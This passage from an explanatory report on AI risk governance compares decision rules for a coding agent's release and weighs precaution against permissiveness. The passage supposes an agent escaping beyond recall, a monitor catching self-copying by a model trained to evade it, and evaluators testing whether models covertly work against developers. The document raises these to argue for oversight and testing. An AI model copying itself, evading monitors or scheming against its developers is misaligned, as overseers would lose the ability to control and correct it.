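| Risk | A limit on residual risk, with ALARP below it | The limit, and how many entries share it |
| Uncertainty about reversible harm | Robust decision making, with minimax regret as a check | The range and a realistic list of options |
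| Uncertainty about irreversible harm | Precaution based on a credible scenario, and stricter methods as severity rises | The evidence that would justify relaxing the restrictions |
| Ambiguity | A separate decision table for each definition or group | Who decides if the tables disagree |
| Ignorance | Limits on access, gradual release and the ability to withdraw | How quickly staff can withdraw the system |

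Marginal risk works best when the baseline is in the "risk" row, as it is for common kinds of cybercrime. Maximin is useful only when the worst result is intolerable and delay would do little harm.

None of the three rules in the release example works under ignorance, because each requires a complete list of cases. A company can instead limit how much harm any surprise could do. It might first release the coding agent to 100 customers, without giving the agent access to rented servers, and extend the release only if staff have shown that they can withdraw it from all 100 within an hour. This acceptance rule depends on the company's ability to respond, which staff can test directly.

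### Paralysis and permission

Critics of precaution say that it stops useful work to prevent harms that may never happen. Rippe and Willemsen describe such a complaint about Swiss rules for gene editing. The authorities put all the new techniques through strict authorisation, although some of the changes are undetectable or could have arisen naturally. Precaution can also increase other dangers, as in HSE's example of a ban on one solvent that leads factories to use a more hazardous one.

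In the release example, with the smaller losses and the 1% guess, the expected value of restricted release is €29 million lower than that of full release. A company that restricted ten such products would give up €290 million of expected value, which is more than the €200 million that one severe failure would cost it. With the larger losses, it would give up €236 million, far less than the €1 billion cost of one severe failure. Restricting every product is therefore wasteful, but restricting the few that could cause enormous harm may be worth the expected value given up.

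The opposite complaint is that companies treat the lack of a number as permission to go ahead with a product, because nobody has shown that the risk exceeds the limit. The "measurable" criterion in OpenAI's framework makes this mistake easier, and competition makes it tempting. OpenAI says that its pause in training put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

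The objection that a rule causes paralysis is strongest against rules that require proof of safety, because nobody can provide that proof for loss of control. It is much weaker against HSE's version, which requires a good reason to expect serious harm and allows measures well short of a ban. The objection that a rule is too permissive applies to any rule that has no effect until somebody produces a measurement. Companies have more control over this problem, because they decide what to measure. For irreversible harms, it is also the more serious objection, because a company can lift an unnecessary restriction next year but may be unable to recall an agent that has escaped.

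Restrictions still need a condition for ending them. The company could withhold the coding agent's server access for six months and state in advance what would restore it, such as monitoring software that catches 95 of 100 copying attempts by a model trained to evade it. If the software passes this test, the restriction ends. If it fails, or if nobody runs the test, the restriction continues and the risk owner has to explain the delay to the board. This gives the product team a reason to pay for the test, which it would not have if the agent could keep its access until somebody proved it dangerous.

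Someone other than the product team should judge the result. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has given four outside evaluators "deep access" to its models and systems, under political pressure and after California sued it over incidents including the Hugging Face break-in. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and if OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Such access makes a self-serving estimate easier to expose. The evaluators would have more influence over releases if a company also agreed to keep its restrictions in place whenever they found the evidence inconclusive.
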